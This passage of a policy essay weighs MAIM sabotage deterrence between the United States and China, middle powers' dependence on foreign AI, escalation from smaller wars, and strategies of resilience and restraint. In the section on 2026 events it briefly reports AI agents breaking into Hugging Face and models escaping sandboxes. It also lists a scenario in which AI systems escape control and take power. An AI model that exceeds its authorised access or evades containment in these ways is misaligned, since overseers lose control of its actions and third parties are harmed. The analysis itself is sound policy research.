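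The plan is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI objects that a state can't make a believable threat against something it can't yet observe. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage, which is easy because most laboratories have weak security, and add inspections later. This could work while security stays weak, but even then a state would have trouble telling spies who monitor its progress from spies who steal its methods.

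### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

MIRI distinguishes between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the state elsewhere even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which is usually more reliable but has to work nearly every time when the prize is large.

Suppose careful AI development is worth 10 to a state, sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100, and a ruined project is worth nothing. Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of stopping the project. If rivals also did damage worth 50 elsewhere whenever the state raced, a 40% chance would be enough to deter it. Punishment can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but it means attacking things that have nothing to do with AI, which is much more likely to start a war.

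Whether sabotage could be that reliable is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest it could be, because data centres are huge and hard to hide or bury, and supply chains are fragile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach only level two or three. Well-resourced states can breach security at those levels, and companies would need much more than a few months to reach the top ones.

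However, an intruder who can enter a project may still be unable to end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI progress but did not stop it. He admits the sample is small, and the players only imagined the sabotage, so the exercises are better evidence of what governments might try than of what would work.

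Rehman and colleagues add that a threat to destroy the project may not give its owner much reason to stop, because stopping also means losing the project. A government that would lose it either way may as well continue and hope the attack fails. It might even finish before its rivals act, and then be strong enough to prevent an attack.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can help even when it does not stop a project. They argue that threats to sabotage projects using the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones. A rival that insisted on the riskiest methods would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to talk at all would reveal its intentions. The last claim is the weakest, because a state may harden its data centres simply out of fear of attack. RAND researchers who oppose MAIM recommend that the United States harden its own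 for defensive reasons, and under MAIM, China might take that as a bid for dominance.

### Is the response in proportion, and does obedience pay?

Most governments now regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war. The RAND critics call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this treats self-defence as aggression, because a bid for total dominance is the more coercive act. They expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and note that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

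If attitudes do change, they must change in both governments together, because escalating in small steps helps only if both sides agree on which steps are small. Suppose Beijing comes to see an American training run as an attack on its survival, while Washington still sees it as commercial research. An act that Beijing considers mild and defensive would then look to Washington like an unprovoked attack on its economy.

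A threat of sabotage must also come with a promise not to sabotage a state that complies. A state has little reason to comply if its rival will sabotage it anyway, and a rival that is behind gains from every delay. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. That may be true of the threat, but the promise does depend on it, because nobody can punish a state for breaking the promise if nobody can trace the sabotage.

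Suppose that holding back is still worth 10 to a state, while secretly sabotaging a compliant rival is worth 20 if the state gets away with it and −20 if the rival identifies the saboteur and retaliates. The state will keep its promise only if it thinks it has at least a 25% chance of being caught.

### Does the scheme have a stable outcome?

Another objection is that MAIM has no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. If superintelligence offers an unlimited prize, any chance of evading sabotage makes racing worthwhile. With the numbers above, sabotage must work 99% of the time to deter racing for a prize of 1,000. But a finite prize allows a stable outcome if sabotage is reliable enough against a state that races and traceable enough to protect one that does not. MIRI notes that leaders are often risk-averse, which also helps MAIM. They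 may give up a small chance of an enormous gain if failure would waste a huge investment or make war more likely.

One formal model explains why fear of disaster may not be enough without some such threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first considers a nuclear first strike, which becomes worthwhile when the prize reaches

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from nuclear retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, the prize has to be worth 102 when D is 100, and 1,002 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive.

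In the model's version of the AGI race, even enormous harm from a disaster, D, gives a state no reason to wait. Each state expects its rival to go ahead, so it thinks disaster is just as likely if it waits. Sabotage could give states a reason to wait, since it would hurt the state that races and spare the one that waits. This is a good argument for some kind of enforceable penalty, though inspections with agreed penalties could provide one without a standing threat of attack. The finding that D doesn't matter also depends on the assumption that waiting makes no difference to the danger. In the earlier game with two states, a state could reduce the danger by holding back if its rival did too.

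### What has to be true?

Oscar Delaney returned to the question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in December 2025, after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to their critics. He considers a case where the United States leads and China might attack, and identifies three claims that must all be true for MAIM to restrain the United States.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70%. Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.
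- If it expects this, China acts and delays American AI by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%. China would have a strong motive, but it might fear escalation or expect to catch up by copying or theft.
- If China acts, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He also puts this at about 60%. Most Americans would prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, but Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, since China has a history of "final warnings" that led to nothing.

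Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows American AI by six months or more. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. If these guesses are roughly right, there is a 40% chance that neither side gives way whenever China attacks.

That situation resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks Chicken fits the whole AI race better than the stable deterrence of the Cold War does.

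The percentages are one researcher's judgements, and the claims are not fully independent. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response. The list still helps show which claim each critic disputes. Someone who thinks superintelligence could not overcome nuclear weapons doubts the first claim, while the argument that data centres could move underground counts mainly against the third.

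### What have the events of 2026 changed?

Faster AI progress gives rivals less time to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, although MIRI notes that others expect it could be too quick for rivals to respond. Suppose it would take 12 months, and a rival government needs five to confirm what is happening and decide what to do, which leaves seven months to act. If research ran twice as fast, the government would have only one month to act.

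The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also shows how hard the red line would be to apply. Anthropic has not crossed the line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew, because people still direct its research. A foreign government without good spies might not have noticed the acceleration.

AI agents can also carry out attacks that no government ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If they had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing could have taken it for the first step on the ladder and responded with a step of its own. A government that had ordered sabotage could also blame a runaway agent, and its rival would find that excuse harder to dismiss than it would have a year earlier.

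These incidents also make the fear of an uncontrolled AI more concrete. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) notes that in September China's state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the isolated systems in which developers test them. In response to the escapes, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, called for American and Chinese red lines on self-improving models.

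Chinese alarm makes Delaney's first claim somewhat more likely, though fearing cyberattacks falls well short of expecting to lose great-power status. Even if the probability of that claim rose from 70% to 90% and the others stayed the same, the overall chance would rise only from 25% to 32%. The chance of an attack that the United States resists would also rise, from 17% to 22%.

### A forecast or a recommendation?

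Hendrycks and colleagues make both a prediction and a recommendation, and critics have complained that they conflate the two. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they say they expect MAIM to become "the default regime" and also tell the United States what it must do to make MAIM work.

MAIM has limited support as a forecast so far. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Since then, the American government has raced openly. Its Genesis Mission order of November 2025 compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) points out. Yet Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither country seemed to expect a sudden and decisive shift. Successful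 covert sabotage might stay secret, and neither country has yet come close to the point at which Hendrycks and colleagues would expect a severe attack.

The recommendation could be wrong even if the forecast is right. A government that expects sabotage could leave its data centres exposed to reassure its rivals, or it could protect them and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help to make AI safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who expects slower and more manageable progress doesn't have that reason to accept the risk.

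Mazarr belongs to the second group. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI systems harder to disrupt.

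Hendrycks and Khoja oppose making AI projects secret and heavily protected, because they think a race between such projects would end in panic. Their warning is strongest if automated research can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If it can't, protecting data centres is much less dangerous than they fear, and publicly threatening to attack those centres adds a risk of war without preventing much.

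## How would allies, smaller states and armed groups be affected?

Most governments have no superintelligence project and use AI that American or Chinese companies build. The rivalry between the United States and China will largely determine what AI other governments can get and on what terms. The stronger of these states, which researchers call middle powers, include Japan, South Korea and the larger European countries. They are rich enough to want advanced AI for their industries and armed forces, but none of them can produce every part of it.

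### Dependence on foreign AI

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites this as evidence that a country can keep its formal sovereignty while losing control of systems it depends on. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that middle powers' armed forces are also adopting foreign models, often without adequate protection against losing access to them.

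Chips are harder to replace than models. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry. Japanese companies can supply the factory data, but Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. A country can keep an open-weight model once it has downloaded it, but it still needs chips to run it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-Source AI Critical for Middle Powers' Global Standing* adds that free models can tie a country to one family of software and standards.

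Full independence in AI is out of reach for almost every country, so Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making more decisions independently. Five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. By comparison, the European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors.

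Leicht concludes in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import the best AI rather than try to build it, because having weaker AI than their attackers would leave them less secure. The June suspension shows the risk of relying on imports. However, a national model that lagged far behind would be a poor defence against cyberattacks, so there is a stronger case for importing the best models and keeping a weaker national one in reserve than for doing either alone.

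### What can a middle power do?

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), describes four strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Something to bargain with | Foreign firms may buy it, or a great power may restrict its trade |
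| Align with one great power | The United Arab Emirates, a partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | Fast access to advanced AI | Little room to object if the great power changes course |
| Share resources with other states | The European Union | Scale and joint bargaining power | Members disagree and act slowly |
| Hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with some national systems | Japan | Freedom to switch suppliers | High costs, and suspicion from all sides |

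A specialised industry gives a country leverage only while the country controls it. In 2014, Google bought the British company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain, though many people there saw it at the time as a vote of confidence in the country's AI industry.

Hedging between AI suppliers works badly if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose a government uses two suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if both suppliers use American chips, and there is an 8% chance that new export rules will stop them both, the chance of losing both is at least 8%.

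Some middle powers also build their own models. In South Korea, government-backed companies are competing to do so. The country produced eight of the models Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. This is a good result for a country of its size, though the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their efforts on AI for machines and industry. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the partners could not beat it on price. They might still win contracts for hospitals, power grids and railways, whose owners may care more about who controls a system than about what it costs. But a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars, and the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

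Middle powers can also bargain, because American AI companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, since the United States could retaliate by restricting access to chips or cloud services. But American officials know about this dependence even if nobody mentions it, and it gives them some reason for restraint.

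### Pressure on alliances

Blocs are already forming around AI. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories, aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and models. The European Union joined in late June 2026, although France at first opposed this. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

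Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Brookings points out that the draft does not mention China, so the wording could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some American officials want, not of settled policy.

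Allies of a great power have long feared both that it will abandon them and that it will drag them into its wars. Dependence on AI adds to both fears. The June suspension showed how quickly an ally could lose access to American models. The March 2026 attacks on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, Chatham House's main example of successful alignment, showed that hosting American computers can make a country a target. If China ever wanted to slow American AI, data centres in allied countries might look like safer targets because attacking them would not mean striking the American homeland.

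A weaker ally that lost faith in American protection might also follow North Korea and seek its own nuclear weapons. This would be dangerous because it would create new rivalries and new chances for accidents.

### RAND's eight futures

How much the United States will need its allies depends partly on how many countries and companies can build AGI. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) make this the main variable in eight scenarios. They reviewed existing research, drafted the scenarios and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They then revised the scenarios and set out what would have to be true for each to happen.

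| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | The United States dominates, as it did in the 1990s |
| Its rivals gain | A second Cold War, with China at rough parity | China dominates |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and armed groups | AI systems escape control and take power |
| Development stops or slows | A treaty follows a serious accident, but both sides cheat | China uses or threatens force to stop the American lead |

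Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for the size of their effects, so the table does not show which are likely. Many interviewees thought that a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than many, because wide access would also help people who want to do harm. Governments can influence how concentrated development is. Export controls on chips tend to concentrate it, while stolen models, open releases and cheaper training spread it.

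The United States gains in both futures in the table's first row, but its allies do much better in the coalition of democracies than in the future where the United States dominates alone. In the coalition, the United States needs its allies because it cannot keep chip-making equipment from China without their cooperation. If it dominates alone, it relies far less on other countries and decides who may use its AGI, so its allies would depend on it for access.

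The table has no separate row for a future in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues cover this outcome under the first two results because they expect one side to gain more than the other. It may be the most important outcome for a middle power. Pruet and colleagues warn that if powerful AI requires vastly more compute than today's models, weaker states could fall so far behind that their armed forces become irrelevant. The RAND interviews were mostly with AI experts, which Pavel and colleagues say may have drawn attention away from causes other than technology.

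### AI companies as actors

Private companies own most of what the great powers are competing over. They train the models, run most of the data centres and choose their customers, within limits that governments set. A company's decision about where to build or whom to supply can therefore matter to a middle power as much as a trade agreement does. Mistral, France's leading AI company, relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

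Companies also influence what governments believe about the AI race. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, argue that governments need better information from AI laboratories, just as Cold War strategists needed help from nuclear scientists. The companies do know the most about their own systems. But unlike those scientists, they sell their work to the public, and they gain customers and investment if governments believe that AI will decide the balance of power.

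Companies disagree, however, about selling chips to China. Nvidia profits from these sales, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to keep advanced hardware out of China. Both can say that their policy serves American leadership. A government that hears mainly from companies may get good technical information mixed with advice that serves the companies' own interests.

In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its models. Anthropic complied, but it could not tell foreign users from American ones, so Americans lost access too. The suspension gave foreign customers a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, which is the opposite of what export controls are meant to achieve.

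In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose giving companies a formal role in keeping the peace. Leading states and firms would form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. Countries without a leading AI company would probably have to accept standards that others wrote.

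### Could a smaller war draw in the great powers?

Research on AI and war has focused on direct conflict between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether this focus neglects smaller wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, which great powers fight through local partners. They test the usual assumption that smaller wars matter far less than great-power wars as a source of catastrophe against the possibility that the two are within a factor of ten in importance.

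For direct escalation, they multiply four factors:

P = R<sub>conflict</sub> × R<sub>involvement</sub> × R<sub>escalation</sub> × (1 − R<sub>de-escalation</sub>)

The risk that smaller conflicts lead to war between great powers depends on how often those conflicts occur, how often great powers back opposing sides in them, how often the conflicts with such backing escalate, and how often leaders fail to defuse the escalation.

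Suppose, for illustration, that two such conflicts begin each year, great powers back opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and leaders defuse 95% of the escalations. That gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.002 great-power wars a year, or one every 500 years on average. If AI raised involvement to 40% and escalation to 20%, the rate would quadruple to 0.008, or one war every 125 years. If leaders then defused only 90% of escalations, the rate would double again.

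The factors may not rise together, though. Great powers often use proxies so they can deny involvement and avoid fighting each other. If AI made proxy wars cheaper and easier to deny, involvement might double while escalation halved, leaving their product unchanged.

Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways smaller wars could lead to a great-power war. They use British intelligence's standard phrases for probability to express how confident they are.

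- Proxy wars and alliance promises could pull great powers in directly. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea, for example, might trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. AI could add autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target and leave less time for diplomacy. Kempkey and colleagues think this is "somewhat likely" to make great-power war more probable, though the increase may be small.
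- Smaller wars could also damage relations between great powers in general. Military governments in the Sahel have expelled French forces and turned to Russia, and faked images make it harder for rivals to trust what they see. Kempkey and colleagues judge a destabilising effect "somewhat likely" in the near term and "likely" as AI advances. Tools that verify where an image came from could reduce it.
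- Armies also use smaller wars to test AI weapons, which could speed up an arms race. Ukraine's Avengers system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain that such wars speed up military AI. They consider a resulting rise in the risk of great-power war plausible, but uncertain and possibly modest, partly because drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders.

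The Cold War is the main evidence against the first of these. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy wars in that period, but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They say direct war was avoided because leaders managed a high risk, sometimes only barely, with hours to decide and well-tested ways to communicate. AI could leave leaders less time to decide.

The fact that no proxy war led to a war between the superpowers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 50 proxy wars had carried a 1% chance of a superpower war, there would still have been a 61% chance that none occurred. Chinese and American troops did fight each other in Korea, which matters more for today's rivalry than the absence of a Soviet-American war.

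Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the risk of direct great-power war, so they give no ratio between the two dangers. They state how confident they are that a risk will rise, but not how much it will rise. Suppose direct confrontation carried a 1% risk of war each year and smaller wars added 0.02%. If AI doubled the risk from smaller wars, it would rise as they predict, but direct confrontation would still be 25 times as dangerous. Their study gives good reason to investigate smaller wars, but it does not show that the gap is less than tenfold.

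### Weapons and subversion by small groups

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks AGI is more likely to threaten national security by helping small groups than by helping one great power conquer another. Nuclear weapons make invading a great power very dangerous, but they do little to deter a few people with no territory to defend. He worries most about biological and chemical weapons, and thinks AGI might also make radiological or even nuclear weapons easier to obtain. A state that used a deadly germ would risk retaliation and might infect its own people, but a small group might not care about either risk.

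Even a little extra help from AI could matter because so many people would have access to it. Suppose one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would attempt a mass-casualty attack. If each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 8%. If AI doubled each person's chance to 0.2%, the overall chance would be about 15%.

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI gives novices that kind of help is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February by Hong and colleagues, reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

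The trial is much weaker evidence about later models or small effects. With about 76 people in each group, if AI raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, roughly eight people would succeed with it and four without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Models have also improved since the trial. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. This was a precaution and does not show that a novice has built such a weapon with the model's help.

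Knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Fearon notes that making and spreading a chemical or biological weapon on a large scale brings new difficulties and makes detection easier. He considers a contagious germ a particular danger because it would remove much of that obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues likewise expect AI to increase the number and success rate of attempted attacks more than their severity, because the physical work remains hard.

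People can learn practical skills in smaller wars that a chatbot cannot teach, and those skills can spread to groups otherwise uninvolved in the war. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. According to later reports, people linked to the cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones. The rise began before those reports, so this training cannot explain most of it, and the cartels have so far gained human skill, not advanced AI.

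Fearon's other concern is subversion, meaning influence campaigns that make people distrust their governments and one another. He doubts that AGI could persuade most of a population to believe whatever the AGI's owner wanted. He expects it to divide people further instead, which would make it harder for a society to act together, including on the dangers of AI. Social media already has this effect without much help from AI, so it will be hard to tell how much AI adds.

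Fearon compares these dangers with conquest, which nuclear weapons already make unlikely. He does not show that they are greater than the danger of an unplanned nuclear war, which a small group could help to start. If a group with loose ties to Beijing or Washington released a dangerous germ, the country under attack would have to decide whether the other government was responsible, perhaps while faked recordings of that government's leaders spread online.

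## What can one state do to prepare?

No government can decide by itself how fast AI advances or what its rivals do with it. But a government can protect its AI industry, give rivals less reason to fear it, watch their progress and practise for a crisis without waiting for a treaty. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point to the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset an American president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the trends behind it.

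| Danger | What a state can do | Who acts | Cost and time | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival attacks its AI programme | Copy models, spread out and harden data centres | AI companies, with public money | Copies are cheap and take days; new sites cost billions and take years | Rivals may see a bid for dominance, and spies have more sites to target |
| A rival fears domination | Limit its own use of AI-derived weapons | Legislature, defence ministry, AI companies | Little money but some freedom of action; months to years | New rules may suggest that such weapons already exist |
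| It misjudges a rival's progress | Require reports from companies and spy on rivals | Regulators and intelligence agencies | Months for new rules, years for good spies | Thieves could find many secrets in one place |
| Leaders make a hasty decision | Hold exercises and write plans | Senior officials | A few days of their time each year | A leaked exercise may look like a plan to attack |
| AI accidents disrupt daily life | Build backups for power, banks and hospitals | Infrastructure operators and local governments | Expensive; years | People who feel safe may take more risks |

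The costs and times are rough judgements. Mitre's warning that progress on one problem can worsen another also applies here. His example in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) is a moratorium that lasts until developers are certain they can control their systems. It would deal with AI that escapes control but might let China or another country get ahead.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

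In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on AI development. A state can protect its programme, by hardening or hiding it, so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, so that a rival would expect to lose more than it gained by attacking. Or it can reassure the rival, for example by being more open or sharing technology, so that the rival is better off leaving the programme alone.

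In a simple version of the rival's decision, it attacks if

qG − C − rP > S

where q is the chance that the attack works, G is what success is worth, C is the cost of attacking, r is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, P is the damage from retaliation, and S is the value of leaving the programme alone. Suppose G is 100, q is 0.6, C is 10, r is 0.3, P is 50 and S is 20. The left-hand side is 35, so the rival attacks. Protection that cut q to 0.4 would reduce it to 15 and prevent the attack. Reassurance would have to raise S to at least 35, and a threat would have to raise P to at least 100.

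Threats work badly against attacks that are hard to trace. If r is only 0.1, P has to be at least 300, and few rivals would believe a threat of such heavy retaliation for a fire at a power station. Smaller improvements in all three approaches may be easier. If q falls to 0.5, r rises to 0.4 and S rises to 25, the rival no longer attacks.

The approaches can also interfere with each other. A hidden data centre is harder to attack, but rivals have less evidence of what it is being used for. Sharing technology may reassure a rival, but it also helps the rival catch up.

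### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, relies mostly on protection. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, which is possible only if enough weapons survive. Rideout applies this idea to a period of years. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast interview, Mueller compares it to the change between the 1950s, when many people feared a surprise nuclear attack, and the late 1960s. By then both superpowers could be reasonably confident that their weapons would survive, and crises had become less intense.

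Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disasters, above all a ruinous war with China, and on keeping its options open. Their strategy aims neither to win the AGI race nor to slow it down. They think governments have only limited influence over the technology and cannot see far ahead, and they compare AGI's arrival to shooting unmapped rapids, where staying afloat is a large part of the task.

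Preparing requires two kinds of investment. One would make the American AI industry, including its data centres and the power and chips they need, harder to disrupt. The other would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends similar protection for AI, as well as preparations across society. For instance, operators of essential services would practise running them with some systems out of action.

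Resilience gives a rival less reason to attack. Suppose an attacker can destroy four data centres before the victim stops it. The victim would lose 80% of its compute if that compute were split equally among five sites, but only 20% if it were split among 20. Companies often prefer a few huge sites because the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly, so a government would probably have to pay for some of the dispersal.

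Resilience also makes losing the race less frightening. In the earlier game with a 20% chance of disaster, a state holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above two-thirds. If resilience raised the loser's payoff from 0 to 5, a chance above one-half would be enough.

Rideout depends on having time to prepare. Frelinger expects AI to develop unevenly across fields, over a period that could be much longer than some people imagine. If one country's AI went far beyond human abilities within months, most new defences would arrive too late, and a cautious country might be at its rival's mercy. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this objection more serious than it was when Frelinger and Mueller published the strategy in April 2026. It is also a reason to begin with the quickest measures, such as keeping copies of models in several places.

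Some of the spending would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive one. Suppose two economies of equal size would each grow by 5% a year without accidents, but accidents cut growth to 4% in one and 2% in the other. After 20 years, the first would be about 47% larger than the second.

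Another RAND paper, *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026), favours committing to less. It examines seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. It also warns that committing too early or too late would close off options. But a new data centre can take several years to build, so a government that wants the option of dispersal has to start paying for it before knowing whether it will need it.

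### Can a leading state show that it will hold back?

A state's well-protected AI programme may frighten a rival more if the rival thinks that state is about to dominate the world. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. They argue that reassuring other countries is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

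Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm, and losing its independence would do it 100. It then has reason to attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of losing its independence. The rival may think there is a 60% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of losing its independence, so the rival attacks.

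To prevent this, the United States has to reduce only the last figure, from 60% to below 48%. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, that figure would have to fall below 20%. Patell and Guest consider an uncertain rival more realistic and think restraint is much more feasible in that case.

Promises alone are not enough to convince a rival, because an aggressive government would make the same ones. The rival needs to see the United States accept a cost that makes its promises believable. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost.

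| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
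| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth less than domination |

Sunk costs don't show that a state is restrained, even though they look persuasive, because an aggressive state has more to gain by incurring them. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a restrained state. It is worth 120 to an aggressive one, which also expects to gain 100 from dominating its rival later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

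A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate a rival works better, provided it is larger than the gain from domination. The rival then doesn't need to know whether the state is aggressive, because even an aggressive state would do better to keep its promise. But damage to the state's reputation alone is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little power over a state that already dominated them.

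Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. However, assets that are valuable today might not matter much later. If the chips were worth 5% of American output and AI then made the economy ten times larger, they would be worth only 0.5% of it. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force.

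Leaders can also change before the United States gains its advantage. Suppose three new administrations take office by then, and each has an 8% chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one is aggressive is about 22%. That is above the 20% limit for a rival that is certain the United States will get the advantage, so the rival would attack even if it trusted the current president completely.

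A more ambitious approach would make domination impossible instead of only discouraging it. For example, developers could build AI that refuses to help design weapons for dominating other countries. Nobody can yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply remove the refusals. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret model existed and that the AI would not help build a successor without the restriction.

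Weapons could have limits as well. A missile might fire only after an enemy attack, but both sides would have reasons to deceive the system that detects attacks. It would be easier to make a missile shut down over a rival's territory, since it only has to determine where it is. The state would need such limits on most of its arsenal, because its rival would worry about the rest. Patell and Guest also describe a system that would cut power to a state's own military data centres if the state launched a first strike, but a false alarm could disable the state's defences. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything so drastic today.

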